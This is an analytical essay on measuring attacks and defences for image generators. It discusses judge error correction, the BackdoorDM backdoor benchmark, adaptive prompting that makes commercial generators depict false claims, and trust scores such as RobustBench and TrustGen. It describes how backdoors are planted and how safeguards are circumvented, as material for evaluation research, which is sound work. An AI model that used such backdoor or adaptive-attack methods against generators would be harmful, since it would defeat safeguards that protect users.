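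The meaning of the percentage depends on the choice of prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of jailbreaks on language models. Without any attack, the study's judge counted 31% to 52% of them as successes, depending on the model. But many of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A test of concept erasure has the same weakness if some of its prompts describe scenes the developer never meant to block.

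The number of seeds matters because a team can report either the share of images that succeed or the share of prompts that succeed at least once, and the second rises with the number of seeds. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%, because the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

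A backdoor that works on 10% of seeds for every prompt has the same average success rate, 10%, as one that always works on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. With 20 seeds per prompt, though, the first succeeds at least once on 88% of prompts and the second on 10%. Readers therefore need to know how many seeds the researchers used per prompt and how they combined the results.

A classifier, a CLIP score or a large model that answers questions about pictures can be used to judge the output image. The BlackMirror tests showed that a CLIP score can miss a replaced object. In BackdoorDM, BadT2I had a higher CLIP score for the attacker's target than Rickrolling (24.9 against 23.9), but GPT-4o found the cat in only 40% of BadT2I's pictures and 97% of Rickrolling's.

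A low ASR means little without a check on ordinary prompts, because a defence can stop every attack by ruining the generator. Even then, average quality scores can miss damage to a small group of prompts, as SEMAD showed.

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Let a be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

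measured ASR = s · a + f · (1 − a)

Suppose a hypothetical judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks (s) and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones (f). If a defence reduces an attack's true success rate from 20% to 2%, the measured rate falls only from 26% to 11.6%. A tenfold reduction therefore appears as slightly more than a twofold one. Even with a perfect defence, the measured rate would be 10%.

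Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Solving the equation for a gives

a = (measured ASR − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this returns 20% and 2%. In practice, researchers estimate s and f by comparing the judge's answers with human labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the team tested 1,000 pictures in each condition and estimated s and f from 200 labelled pictures, half of them real successes. Lee and colleagues' formula would then give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 26% before the defence and 0% to 8.5% after it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled pictures, so generating more test pictures would help little.

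The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models or attacks being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it measures a success rate of 46% on one and 60% on the other. These figures fit a judge that misses 24% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but misses 10% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse one set of labelled examples across models only if they assume the judge behaves the same way on all of them. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together.

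A detector's error rate probably varies between image generators and between attacks. For example, Farashah and colleagues' nudity detector flagged clothed people with bare shoulders, so an erasure method that makes a model produce more such pictures also raises the detector's error rate. To correct for this, a team would have to label pictures from each model and each attack separately.

Research on judges of text gives further reason for caution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many language-model judges did little better than chance when the attack or the model under test changed, and that averaging several judges didn't solve the problem. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that attackers can manipulate such judges, and that how well a judge resists depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Neither result gives an error rate for image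 judges, but they could also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### How BackdoorDM scores an attack

BackdoorDM runs nine backdoor attacks and four defences under common settings. Its measures cover three aspects of an attack's effect on the model:

- The ASR records whether the attacker's target appears in the picture. For a fixed image or a patch, the benchmark also uses the mean squared error.
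- The preservation success rate (PSR) records how much of the rest of the prompt appears in a picture made with the trigger.
- Accuracy, FID, the CLIP score and LPIPS cover behaviour on ordinary prompts.

The benchmark also records running time and the amount of poisoned data.

GPT-4o calculates the ASR, PSR and accuracy for text-to-image attacks. To measure accuracy on the prompt "two red boats on a lake", it would list the boat, the number of boats, their colour and the lake, and write a yes-or-no question about each. It would then answer the questions from the picture and report the share of "yes" answers. The PSR is calculated the same way but leaves out anything the attacker meant to change. The ASR is based on one extra question, such as whether the picture contains a cat.

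This method works for many kinds of target without training a new classifier each time. However, the questions overlap, so a picture with no boats fails three of the four. In the object-replacement test, GPT-4o only has to say whether the cat is there. A picture with both a cat and the original dog therefore counts as a complete success, and the PSR doesn't correct this because it doesn't cover the dog either. Lin and colleagues did not check GPT-4o's answers against human raters.

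### What the benchmark found

The table shows the attacks that replace a dog with a cat in Stable Diffusion 1.5. ViT is a standard image classifier that gives each picture a single label.

| Attack | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, ViT | PSR | Accuracy on ordinary prompts, GPT-4o | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% | 83.4% | 5 minutes |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 76.3% | 30.3% | 84.3% | 39 minutes |
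| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 17 seconds |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 43.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 44 minutes |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.2% | 83.9% | 3.9 hours |

No attack did best on every measure. Rickrolling nearly always produced a cat but lost almost everything else in the prompt, because this version replaces the whole prompt with "A photo of a cat". EvilEdit produced a cat less often but kept most of the scene.

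Lin and colleagues say that GPT-4o and ViT show similar trends, but only one of the two judges scores EvilEdit above DreamBooth. The attack success rate measured with ViT is 99% of the rate measured with GPT-4o for Rickrolling, but only about 61% for EvilEdit and BadT2I, which preserve most of the scene. A likely reason is that a single-label classifier easily recognises a plain photo of a cat, but may name something else in a busy scene. On ordinary prompts, ViT recognised the dog in only about half of the pictures. If this explanation is right, ViT penalises attacks for preserving the rest of the prompt, even though doing so helps the attacker.

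Other kinds of target were easier to achieve. BadT2I reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6% when adding a patch and 91.3% when imposing a black-and-white style, and Rickrolling reached 96.3% for the same style. Lin and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when the target doesn't conflict with the prompt.

The data-only attack of Pan, Yao and colleagues did much worse, with an ASR of 34.1%. Its original tests used simple prompts such as "A photo of a" followed by a class name, whereas BackdoorDM used detailed captions. Lin and colleagues conclude that poisoning a small part of the dataset is less effective in practice. But this model's accuracy on ordinary prompts was only 19.5% and its FID was 105, so it is a poor test of whether a backdoor works.

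The choice of model also made a large difference. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, ASR fell from 51.3% to 4.4% for DreamBooth and from 40.3% to 8.3% for BadT2I's object attack, but hardly changed for Rickrolling's style attack. Some figures may be wrong, since the results list the same ASR (67.7%) and PSR (67.09%) for BadT2I's patch attack and Textual Inversion.

In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues could not always reproduce the original results. BadDiffusion reported an error of 0.00002 and an FID of 7.51 for its face generator at a 50% poison rate. At the same rate, Lin and colleagues measured an error of 0.26 and an FID of 57.4, which means the attack failed and the ordinary pictures were poor. They suggest the model needed more training.

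#### The defences

TERD detected every triggered input from three noise attacks and raised no false alarms. Elijah's repair raised BadDiffusion's error by 0.34, which largely removed the backdoor, and hardly changed the FID. The repair raised TrojDiff's error by only 0.04 and worsened its FID by almost 12 points. It did not change the error for InviBackdoor, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, so the backdoor survived, although the model's FID improved by 39 points.

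For prompt backdoors, the benchmark tested T2IShield and a defence that replaces words in the prompt with synonyms. Synonym replacement lowered Textual Inversion's ASR from 88.7% to 40.0%, but BadT2I's rose from 40.3% to 83.3%, an increase the paper does not explain.

With T2IShield, the ASR fell to zero for all five object attacks, which would be a perfect result on its own, but the PSR and the accuracy on ordinary prompts also fell to exactly zero. Either the repair destroyed the models or something went wrong in the evaluation. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because T2IShield is meant to change only the trigger's effect. These figures are not good evidence for or against the method.

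### Are generative models too hard to evaluate?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that another decade of research on attacks against language models may produce little meaningful progress. The older task of changing a classifier's answer without changing any pixel by more than, say, 8/255 was well defined. They argue that problems on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They list seven difficulties and judge that research on backdoors and poisoning faces all of them. Image generators share some of these difficulties but avoid others.

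#### Defining the problem

Harmful text has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to recognise it. Some attacks on image generators have a more exact goal. If a backdoor is meant to produce one fixed picture, comparing pixels shows whether it worked. Violence, artistic style and nudity also lack formal definitions, and Komaei Koma and colleagues' judges disagreed widely on them.

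The range of possible attacks is also hard to limit. With classifiers, a small pixel budget helps ensure that the correct label doesn't change. But a jailbreak's harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input, so researchers have no natural reason to limit what the attacker writes. Rando and colleagues add that attackers may fine-tune the model. All of this applies to prompts that bring back an erased concept, but not to protective perturbations, because artists want their pictures to look the same and so have a reason to accept a budget.

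A third difficulty is that researchers can't say exactly which records taught a language model a concept, because its training data is huge, mostly undisclosed and full of near-duplicates. Training a clean copy for comparison can also cost millions of dollars. Concept erasure has the same problem, since a painter's style may appear in any number of pictures. Experiments with noise backdoors on CIFAR-10 largely avoid it because the dataset is small and public, so a team can train a clean model.

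#### Solving it

Automated attacks on language models are weak because text is discrete and gradients give little guidance, so human experts still find better jailbreaks. Prompt attacks on image generators seem to have a similar weakness, which may be why the white-box attack on the erasure method EAP did worse than the black-box one. Pixels, latents and starting noise are continuous, so gradient-based attacks work on them, although gradient masking can mislead the tester.

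Rando and colleagues argue that researchers can't build principled defences without an exact goal and a limit on the attacker. Certificates exist for classifiers because researchers can state both. Researchers also have no accepted way to add noise to a text-to-image model's prompt, which is a similar obstacle.

#### Evaluating it

Almost all the criticism of automated judges also applies to images. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence can score almost perfectly if it filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, since both miss the same cases. Komaei Koma and colleagues reduced this risk by training with one nudity detector and testing with another. A generator's usefulness is also hard to measure, because people use it for many more things than any fixed set of captions covers.

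Experiments on image generators are usually easier to reproduce than those on commercial language models, which companies change without notice, because most use versions of Stable Diffusion that anyone can download. However, these versions are old, and results on them may not apply to current models. Using GPT-4o as the judge also makes results harder to reproduce. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, warn that results are hard to compare when the judge is a commercial model that may change over time.

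Schwinn and colleagues describe a check from research on classifiers, where a stronger attack should do better and one without limits should nearly always succeed. Automated attacks on language models often fail this check even against undefended models. The check still works for attacks on pixels, because an attacker with no limit on pixel changes can replace the whole picture.

#### Objections and a remedy

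Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their argument. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing certain outputs in every context may be easier than getting every answer right. They reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, and that someone can split a harmful request into innocent parts. Image generators have a similar problem, because harmless concepts can combine into an unwanted picture.

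They propose that each paper state whether it demonstrates a real danger or aims at scientific understanding, and that papers of the second kind study small, exact problems. Backdoors in which a trigger in the starting noise produces a fixed image are problems of this kind. But an attacker rarely controls a victim's starting noise, so the attack that is easiest to measure is also among the least useful, and a good score on it is weak evidence about backdoors in prompts.

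### Counting attack and defence papers

A related complaint is that researchers publish too many attacks and too few defences. Zhang counted papers of both kinds in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (May 2026). Among the cited papers from the main computer vision conferences, there were 4.64 attacks per defence at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV. At three general machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defences slightly outnumbered attacks.

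These figures don't cover everything the conferences published. Zhang manually labelled the works cited in 16 survey papers on AI security and privacy, mostly from leading security conferences, as attack, defence or other. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks per defence. Zhang counted another 21 surveys separately, and the 15 that allowed a comparison averaged 2.15 attack papers per defence paper.

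The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends strongly on which surveys are counted. One survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defences, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Adding up all 16 bibliographies without removing duplicates gives 1.40 attacks per defence. Leaving out the black-box survey lowers this to 1.10, and leaving out the certified robustness survey instead raises it to 1.92. The whole-number ratios for ICCV and ECCV also suggest very small numbers of defences, since a ratio of exactly 17 could mean 17 attack papers and one defence.

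None of the 16 surveys is about image generators, so the count is weak evidence about research on diffusion models. The labels are also debatable here. Zhang counts tools that help people avoid facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system. By the same rule, Glaze and other protective perturbations would be attacks too, although their users see them as protection.

Zhang argues that the field holds defences to a stricter standard than attacks, but doesn't want fewer attack papers. An attack paper needs only one case in which a system fails, whereas a defence has to work against many attacks without making the model worse. The gap between DiffPure's first results and later ones shows why researchers are stricter with defences, since one that looks strong in weak tests can give false confidence.

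One reply to the complaint is that researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new areas, but notes that the gap widened as the field grew, when one would expect it to close. Another reply is that plenty of defences already exist and the difficulty is deploying them. Companies may also use unpublished defences, which would make the literature look more one-sided than practice. Zhang agrees that deployment needs more work, but argues that private defences do not help other researchers learn what works.

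## From test results to judgements of trustworthiness

An attack success rate describes one model under one test. People deciding whether to use that model need to know how it will perform against attacks that nobody has tested yet. How much a result helps them depends on the kind of result.

### What a result allows one to conclude

Schwinn and colleagues write the quantity that robustness tests try to estimate as

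δ\*(x) = max d( f(x), f(x̃) ), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model, x is an input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, and d measures how much the output changes. The value δ\* is the most damage an attacker could do, and nobody can compute it exactly for most practical networks. An attack gives a lower bound on δ\* by achieving that much damage, and a certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no allowed input can do more.

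For a classifier, attacks give an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images makes the classifier err on 400 of them, and a certificate for the same perturbation budget covers 350 others. The true robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%. On the remaining 250 images the attack failed but no proof exists, so a better attack might still succeed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that certificates often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially when the model wasn't trained with certification in mind.

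A successful attack is the strongest evidence. One prompt that brings back an erased concept proves the weakness, whatever later tests find. This proof applies only under the attack's threat model, so an attack that needed the model's weights doesn't show that someone who can only send queries could do the same.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence works when more effort went into the attack. Schwinn and colleagues point out that the standard attacks that broke earlier defences often already existed when those defences appeared, so the original teams could have found the failures themselves. Schwinn and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. A test in which the attacker knew nothing about the defence therefore can't show whether the defence works or is merely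 unfamiliar.

Certificates don't have this problem, but each one covers only a single input and perturbation radius. A clean backdoor scan rules out only the backdoors that the scanner can detect.

### A firm choosing between two generators

A hypothetical firm sells printed greeting cards. Customers type a description on its website, and a generator on the firm's own servers draws the card. The firm can choose between two downloadable models, and all the figures for them here are invented.

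The developers of model A erased nudity from it and report that a published set of attack prompts succeeds 2% of the time. A university team later used the model's weights to search for better prompts, which succeeded 40% of the time. Model B is a copy of another generator that somebody fine-tuned for illustrations and uploaded under a pseudonym. The uploader reports an 8% success rate for the same prompts, and nobody else has tested the model.

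Model B has no figure comparable to model A's 40% because nobody has published a search on it, so the missing figure doesn't show that B is safer. The 40% matters to the firm even though its customers never see the weights, because anyone can download model A, search for a working prompt at home and then type it into the firm's website. A private filter behind the generator would make this harder. A fair comparison would run the same search on both models, with the firm's filter switched on and the same judge for the pictures.

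The firm might instead test 300 ordinary card descriptions on each model and find no nudity. If the pictures are independent, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. With 50,000 orders a month, that still allows for up to 500 unwanted pictures a month. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 pictures without nudity, and the result would still hold only for descriptions like the ones it tested.

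Suppose a supplier then offers a nudity filter with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The proof is correct but hardly relevant, because the firm's customers type new prompts rather than retouch finished pictures, and each prompt produces a new picture that may be far from any the certificate covers. The guarantee would be more useful if customers could upload photographs.

Backdoors remain. The firm scans both models and gets no alarm. Before the scan, it put the chance that an anonymous upload contains a backdoor at 2%. The scanner can see about half of the known kinds of backdoor and catches 90% of those, so it misses 55% of all backdoors. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that B has one after a clean scan is

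(0.02 × 0.55) / (0.02 × 0.55 + 0.98) ≈ 1.1%

The scan has roughly halved the risk. Knowing where the file came from may help more. If A's developers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their file, the firm can confirm that nobody replaced it in transit. This doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, but it means the firm has to trust fewer people. For B, a matching fingerprint would only confirm that the file came from an unknown person.

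On these facts, A is the better choice for avoiding backdoors, but the firm can't rank the two on adversarial prompts until it has run the same search on B. Any add-on file the firm later combines with the model needs its own check, because sharing sites generally don't check them for backdoors.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers that Croce and colleagues set up because published robustness figures were so often too high. They run the tests themselves with AutoAttack and accept only models that meet three conditions:

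- The gradient of the output with respect to the input must generally not be zero. A model that rounds its inputs, for instance, gives gradient-based attacks nothing to follow.
- The model must be deterministic, so the same picture always gets the same answer.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture, because calculating gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes too much computation.

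Croce and colleagues exclude random defences partly because EOT, the usual way to attack them, isn't always enough. Robust accuracy also means something different for a model whose answer can change from run to run than for a deterministic one. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can bring real robustness, and their README for the RobustBench software exempts defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, from the criticism that these methods only make attacks harder.

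DiffPure breaks the leaderboard's rule on randomness, and AMRM-Pure breaks its rule on optimisation. Their exclusion doesn't show whether they work. Croce and colleagues restricted the leaderboard to defences that they could test reliably. They admit that this may bias it, and they promise to lift the restrictions when someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

The numbers support that choice. The leaderboard gives both the AutoAttack result and the lowest reported accuracy for each model. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in an early version, adding a further attack lowered the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.06 percentage points. DiffPure's AutoAttack figure, by contrast, was more than 20 points too high. This comparison slightly favours the leaderboard, because the extra attack on those three models was also general-purpose and the models' own developers ran it. Croce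 and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, to guard against defences that fit AutoAttack too closely. Their software also flags its own results when they look unreliable.

The top model in the README's CIFAR-10 list, whose newest entries date from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 72.03% for the classifier trained with diffusion features. An ordinary classifier in the same list scores 94.78% on clean pictures and zero under attack.

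Even a trustworthy figure of this kind covers only one threat. The README includes a small test on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog, in which the ordinary classifier got 74.4% right and three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the leaderboard's order would have misled a firm whose cameras work in fog. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient.

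### Suites that test many qualities at once

Benchmarks for image generators, by contrast, cover many qualities and test each one lightly. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM; Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) scored 26 generators on 12 aspects, including image quality, bias, toxicity, robustness and speed, using 62 sets of prompts and both automatic measures and human ratings.

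Lee and colleagues tested robustness in HEIM by adding typos to ordinary captions and asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the picture matched the description. About half of the models scored lower, but none by more than 0.2 points, and the team concluded that the models were robust to changes in the prompt. That conclusion holds only for accidental changes. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which five deliberately chosen characters substantially changed the content of Stable Diffusion's pictures.

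HEIM reports a model's win rate on each aspect, which is the probability that it beats another model picked at random, but gives no overall score. No model came first on every aspect. minDALL-E had a win rate of 96% on toxicity but only 15% on matching the prompt. A model that often fails to draw what people ask for will also fail to draw much of what it shouldn't, so its good result on toxicity may have little to do with safeguards. Win rates also depend on which models are compared, since adding ten poor models would raise the other models' win rates.

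Huang and colleagues built a newer suite, TrustGen, which scores eight image generators from 0 to 100 on truthfulness (whether the picture matches the prompt), safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. To measure safety, they gave each generator descriptions of violent, sexual or otherwise forbidden scenes and had a vision-language model check the pictures. The safety score is the percentage of pictures without such content. DALL-E 3 scored 94, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 47.

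Huang and colleagues credit DALL-E 3's result of 94 to a moderation system outside the model. The result therefore describes OpenAI's service, whereas someone who downloads Stable Diffusion gets only the model. The team also left out adversarial prompt techniques because they wanted to measure safety in typical use.

TrustGen's robustness test rewords each prompt without changing its meaning and compares the CLIP scores before and after:

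robustness = 1 − |CLIP score before − CLIP score after| / CLIP score before

All eight generators scored between 93 and 95, so their scores hardly differ. A generator that drew the same grey square for every prompt would score very well, because rewording the prompt would not change the picture. A backdoored model would score about as well as a clean one unless a test prompt contained the trigger. People who read "robustness: 94" in a summary might easily mistake it for resistance to attack, which nobody measured.

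### Two tests of commercial generators in October 2026

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test current commercial generators instead of old versions of Stable Diffusion, and both cover pictures that would pass a check for nudity or violence.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures functional visual harm, meaning harm that comes from what a picture enables rather than what it depicts. Such pictures include forged records, fake login screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Language-model agents drafted 750 requests. Five people reviewed those that passed an automatic check, and the benchmark kept the 669 that at least four of them approved. Three multimodal models then scored the pictures from 1 to 5. On a sample of 300 pictures, their scores agreed closely with those of human raters, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.94.

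The 11 generators refused an average of 2.45% of the harmful requests. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%. The pictures scored an average of 4.46 out of 5 for how fully they fulfilled the request.

Across the 11 models, generators that followed the requests better also tended to realise the harm more fully (rank correlation 0.96). Wan 2.7 Image had the lowest harm score, 3.68, so a buyer who looked only at that score would have picked it, even though it also had the lowest refusal rate, 0.45%. Its pictures were less harmful because it drew less well, as may have been the case with minDALL-E in HEIM.

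Zhu and colleagues also tested whether software that screens finished pictures would catch these, using 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Dedicated safety detectors that saw only the picture found between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful ones. The lowest rate came from a version of LlavaGuard, which Farashah and colleagues used to judge nudity. A method that Zhu and colleagues designed around their own definition of functional harm found 90.8% with GPT-5.4 as its base model. It raised no false alarms on the 200 harmless pictures, but with a sample of that size its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

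Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, asked four commercial image generators to present false claims as evidence. They put each of 1,000 claims that human reviewers had confirmed to be false into ten formats, such as a newspaper page, an official notice or a phone alert, for a total of 10,000 requests. They counted an attempt as a success only if GPT-5.4 gave the picture the top score for conveying the claim completely.

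They then repeated the test with an automatic procedure that revised failed requests in response to the results.

| Generator | Success, direct request | Success, adaptive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 89.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 77.0% | 97.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 73.2% | 97.2% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 55.8% | 96.5% |

The best and worst generators are almost 34 points apart on direct requests, where Nano Banana 2 looks clearly safer, but less than two points apart on adaptive requests. The direct test is useful for estimating what casual users will get, but we can learn very little from it about how well the generators resist someone who keeps trying. Even for casual users, it overstates the strength of the safeguards, because a failed attempt may be a botched picture rather than a refusal.

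GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when Ye and colleagues asked them directly. The team therefore tried a defence that makes the generator check the claim before drawing. They report that it intercepted 93.0% of attempts on Nano Banana 2 but only 35.7% on Grok Imagen 2.0. These rates are hard to interpret. The team counts every attempt that falls short of full success as intercepted, yet they report that a keyword filter intercepted only 21.3% of attempts on Nano Banana 2. Without any filter, 44.2% of direct requests to that model had failed, so the two figures must come from different sets of requests.

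Neither benchmark measures how much harm such pictures do in practice. Zhu and colleagues point out that their requests don't reflect how often people ask for such things, and Ye and colleagues didn't measure whether the pictures change what people believe. The requests in FVH-Bench are also fixed in advance, so its 2.45% refusal rate was measured without an attacker who adapts. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might lower even this small rate.

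Neither team's main experiments test for backdoors. The testers accessed the generators through the companies' interfaces, so they could not inspect the weights, choose the starting noise or trace where the training data came from. A generator with a hidden trigger could have produced the same results.

### Developers' reports and official texts

A developer can run tests that outsiders can't, because it has the weights, the training data and the filters. It also decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Huang and colleagues list large companies' disclosures and practices. OpenAI, for example, published a system card for DALL-E 3, which describes safety measures, and it recruits outside experts to look for failures. Amazon adds invisible watermarks to pictures from its Titan generator.

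Such measures show effort, but to draw conclusions about attacks, a reader needs to know what the testers could see, whether they adapted to the safeguards, and whether the filters were on. Google lets customers of its Gemini interface change the thresholds of some filters, so a published failure rate may not apply to those who do. The reader also needs to know which categories of content a report covers, because one limited to nudity and violence would have missed nearly everything that Zhu and colleagues tested.

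Official texts provide a common vocabulary for these questions more than answers to them. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its criteria include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This is the information a threat model needs, but the taxonomy does not provide a test that a model can pass.

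Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be protected, where appropriate, against attacks that include data poisoning and adversarial examples. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test with or a maximum success rate. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its use, so the greeting-card firm probably wouldn't be covered, but a company that used the same generator to make training pictures for a medical classifier might be. For that company, an attack like TEMPO-Diffusion, which carries a backdoor from a generator into a classifier, is the kind of data poisoning the article describes.

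### Is one trust score defensible?

Huang and colleagues average TrustGen's five scores into a single number, weighting each equally. The table shows four of the eight generators.

| Generator | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView-3-Plus | 32.1 | 71.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| DALL-E 3 | 44.8 | 94.0 | 66.1 | 94.4 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
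| FLUX-1.1-Pro | 35.7 | 73.5 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 65.0 | 71.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 35.0 | 47.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 84.8 | 68.9 |

There is a case for a single overall score. A buyer has to choose one generator and will combine the separate scores somehow, perhaps less carefully than a research team would. Equal weights are simple and public. A single ranking may also push developers to work on qualities they would otherwise neglect.

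The total can hide a weakness in one column because strength in another makes up for it. CogView-3-Plus comes first although its safety score is 23 points below DALL-E 3's, because it does better on privacy and fairness. If safety counted for more than about 28% of the total instead of 20%, and the other four columns shared the rest equally, DALL-E 3 would be ahead. The right weight can't be worked out from the data. For the greeting-card firm, safety should probably count for far more than 28%, while a studio that makes pictures only for its own staff might care mostly about truthfulness.

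The ranking also rests on inconsistent figures. The summary table gives DALL-E 3 a fairness score of 66.10, but the paper's section on fairness gives it 92.38. With the higher figure, DALL-E 3 would average 77.8. CogView-3-Plus would average 76.9 even if it matched the best fairness score in that section. The order of the top two therefore depends on which part of the paper is correct.

Ranking generators by their lowest score, to stop strengths from hiding weaknesses, works badly here. Every generator's lowest score is truthfulness, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would come third of the eight despite having the worst safety score. The scales aren't comparable, so a 47 for safety is not meaningfully better than a 35 for truthfulness.

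Schwinn and colleagues raise another objection to combined scores, which is that a low score may reflect a design decision rather than a defence that broke under attack. They give the example of language-model benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never tried to prevent it. They recommend testing each type of harm separately. The same reasoning applies to an image generator whose developers deliberately allow artistic nudity.

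A combined score also doesn't show when evidence is missing. TrustGen doesn't test adversarial prompts or backdoors in image generators, and this omission doesn't lower any model's average. Huang and colleagues themselves say that a high score does not make a model trustworthy in all contexts.

A single score is defensible when it is designed for a stated use. The greeting-card firm could first set minimum requirements, such as a file from a known source and a low success rate in an adaptive prompt search, and reject any generator that fails one. It could then rank the rest with weights that suit its business. RobustBench can publish one number per model without these difficulties because each number measures robustness under one threat model, and the leaderboard's rules exclude models whose scores would be unreliable.
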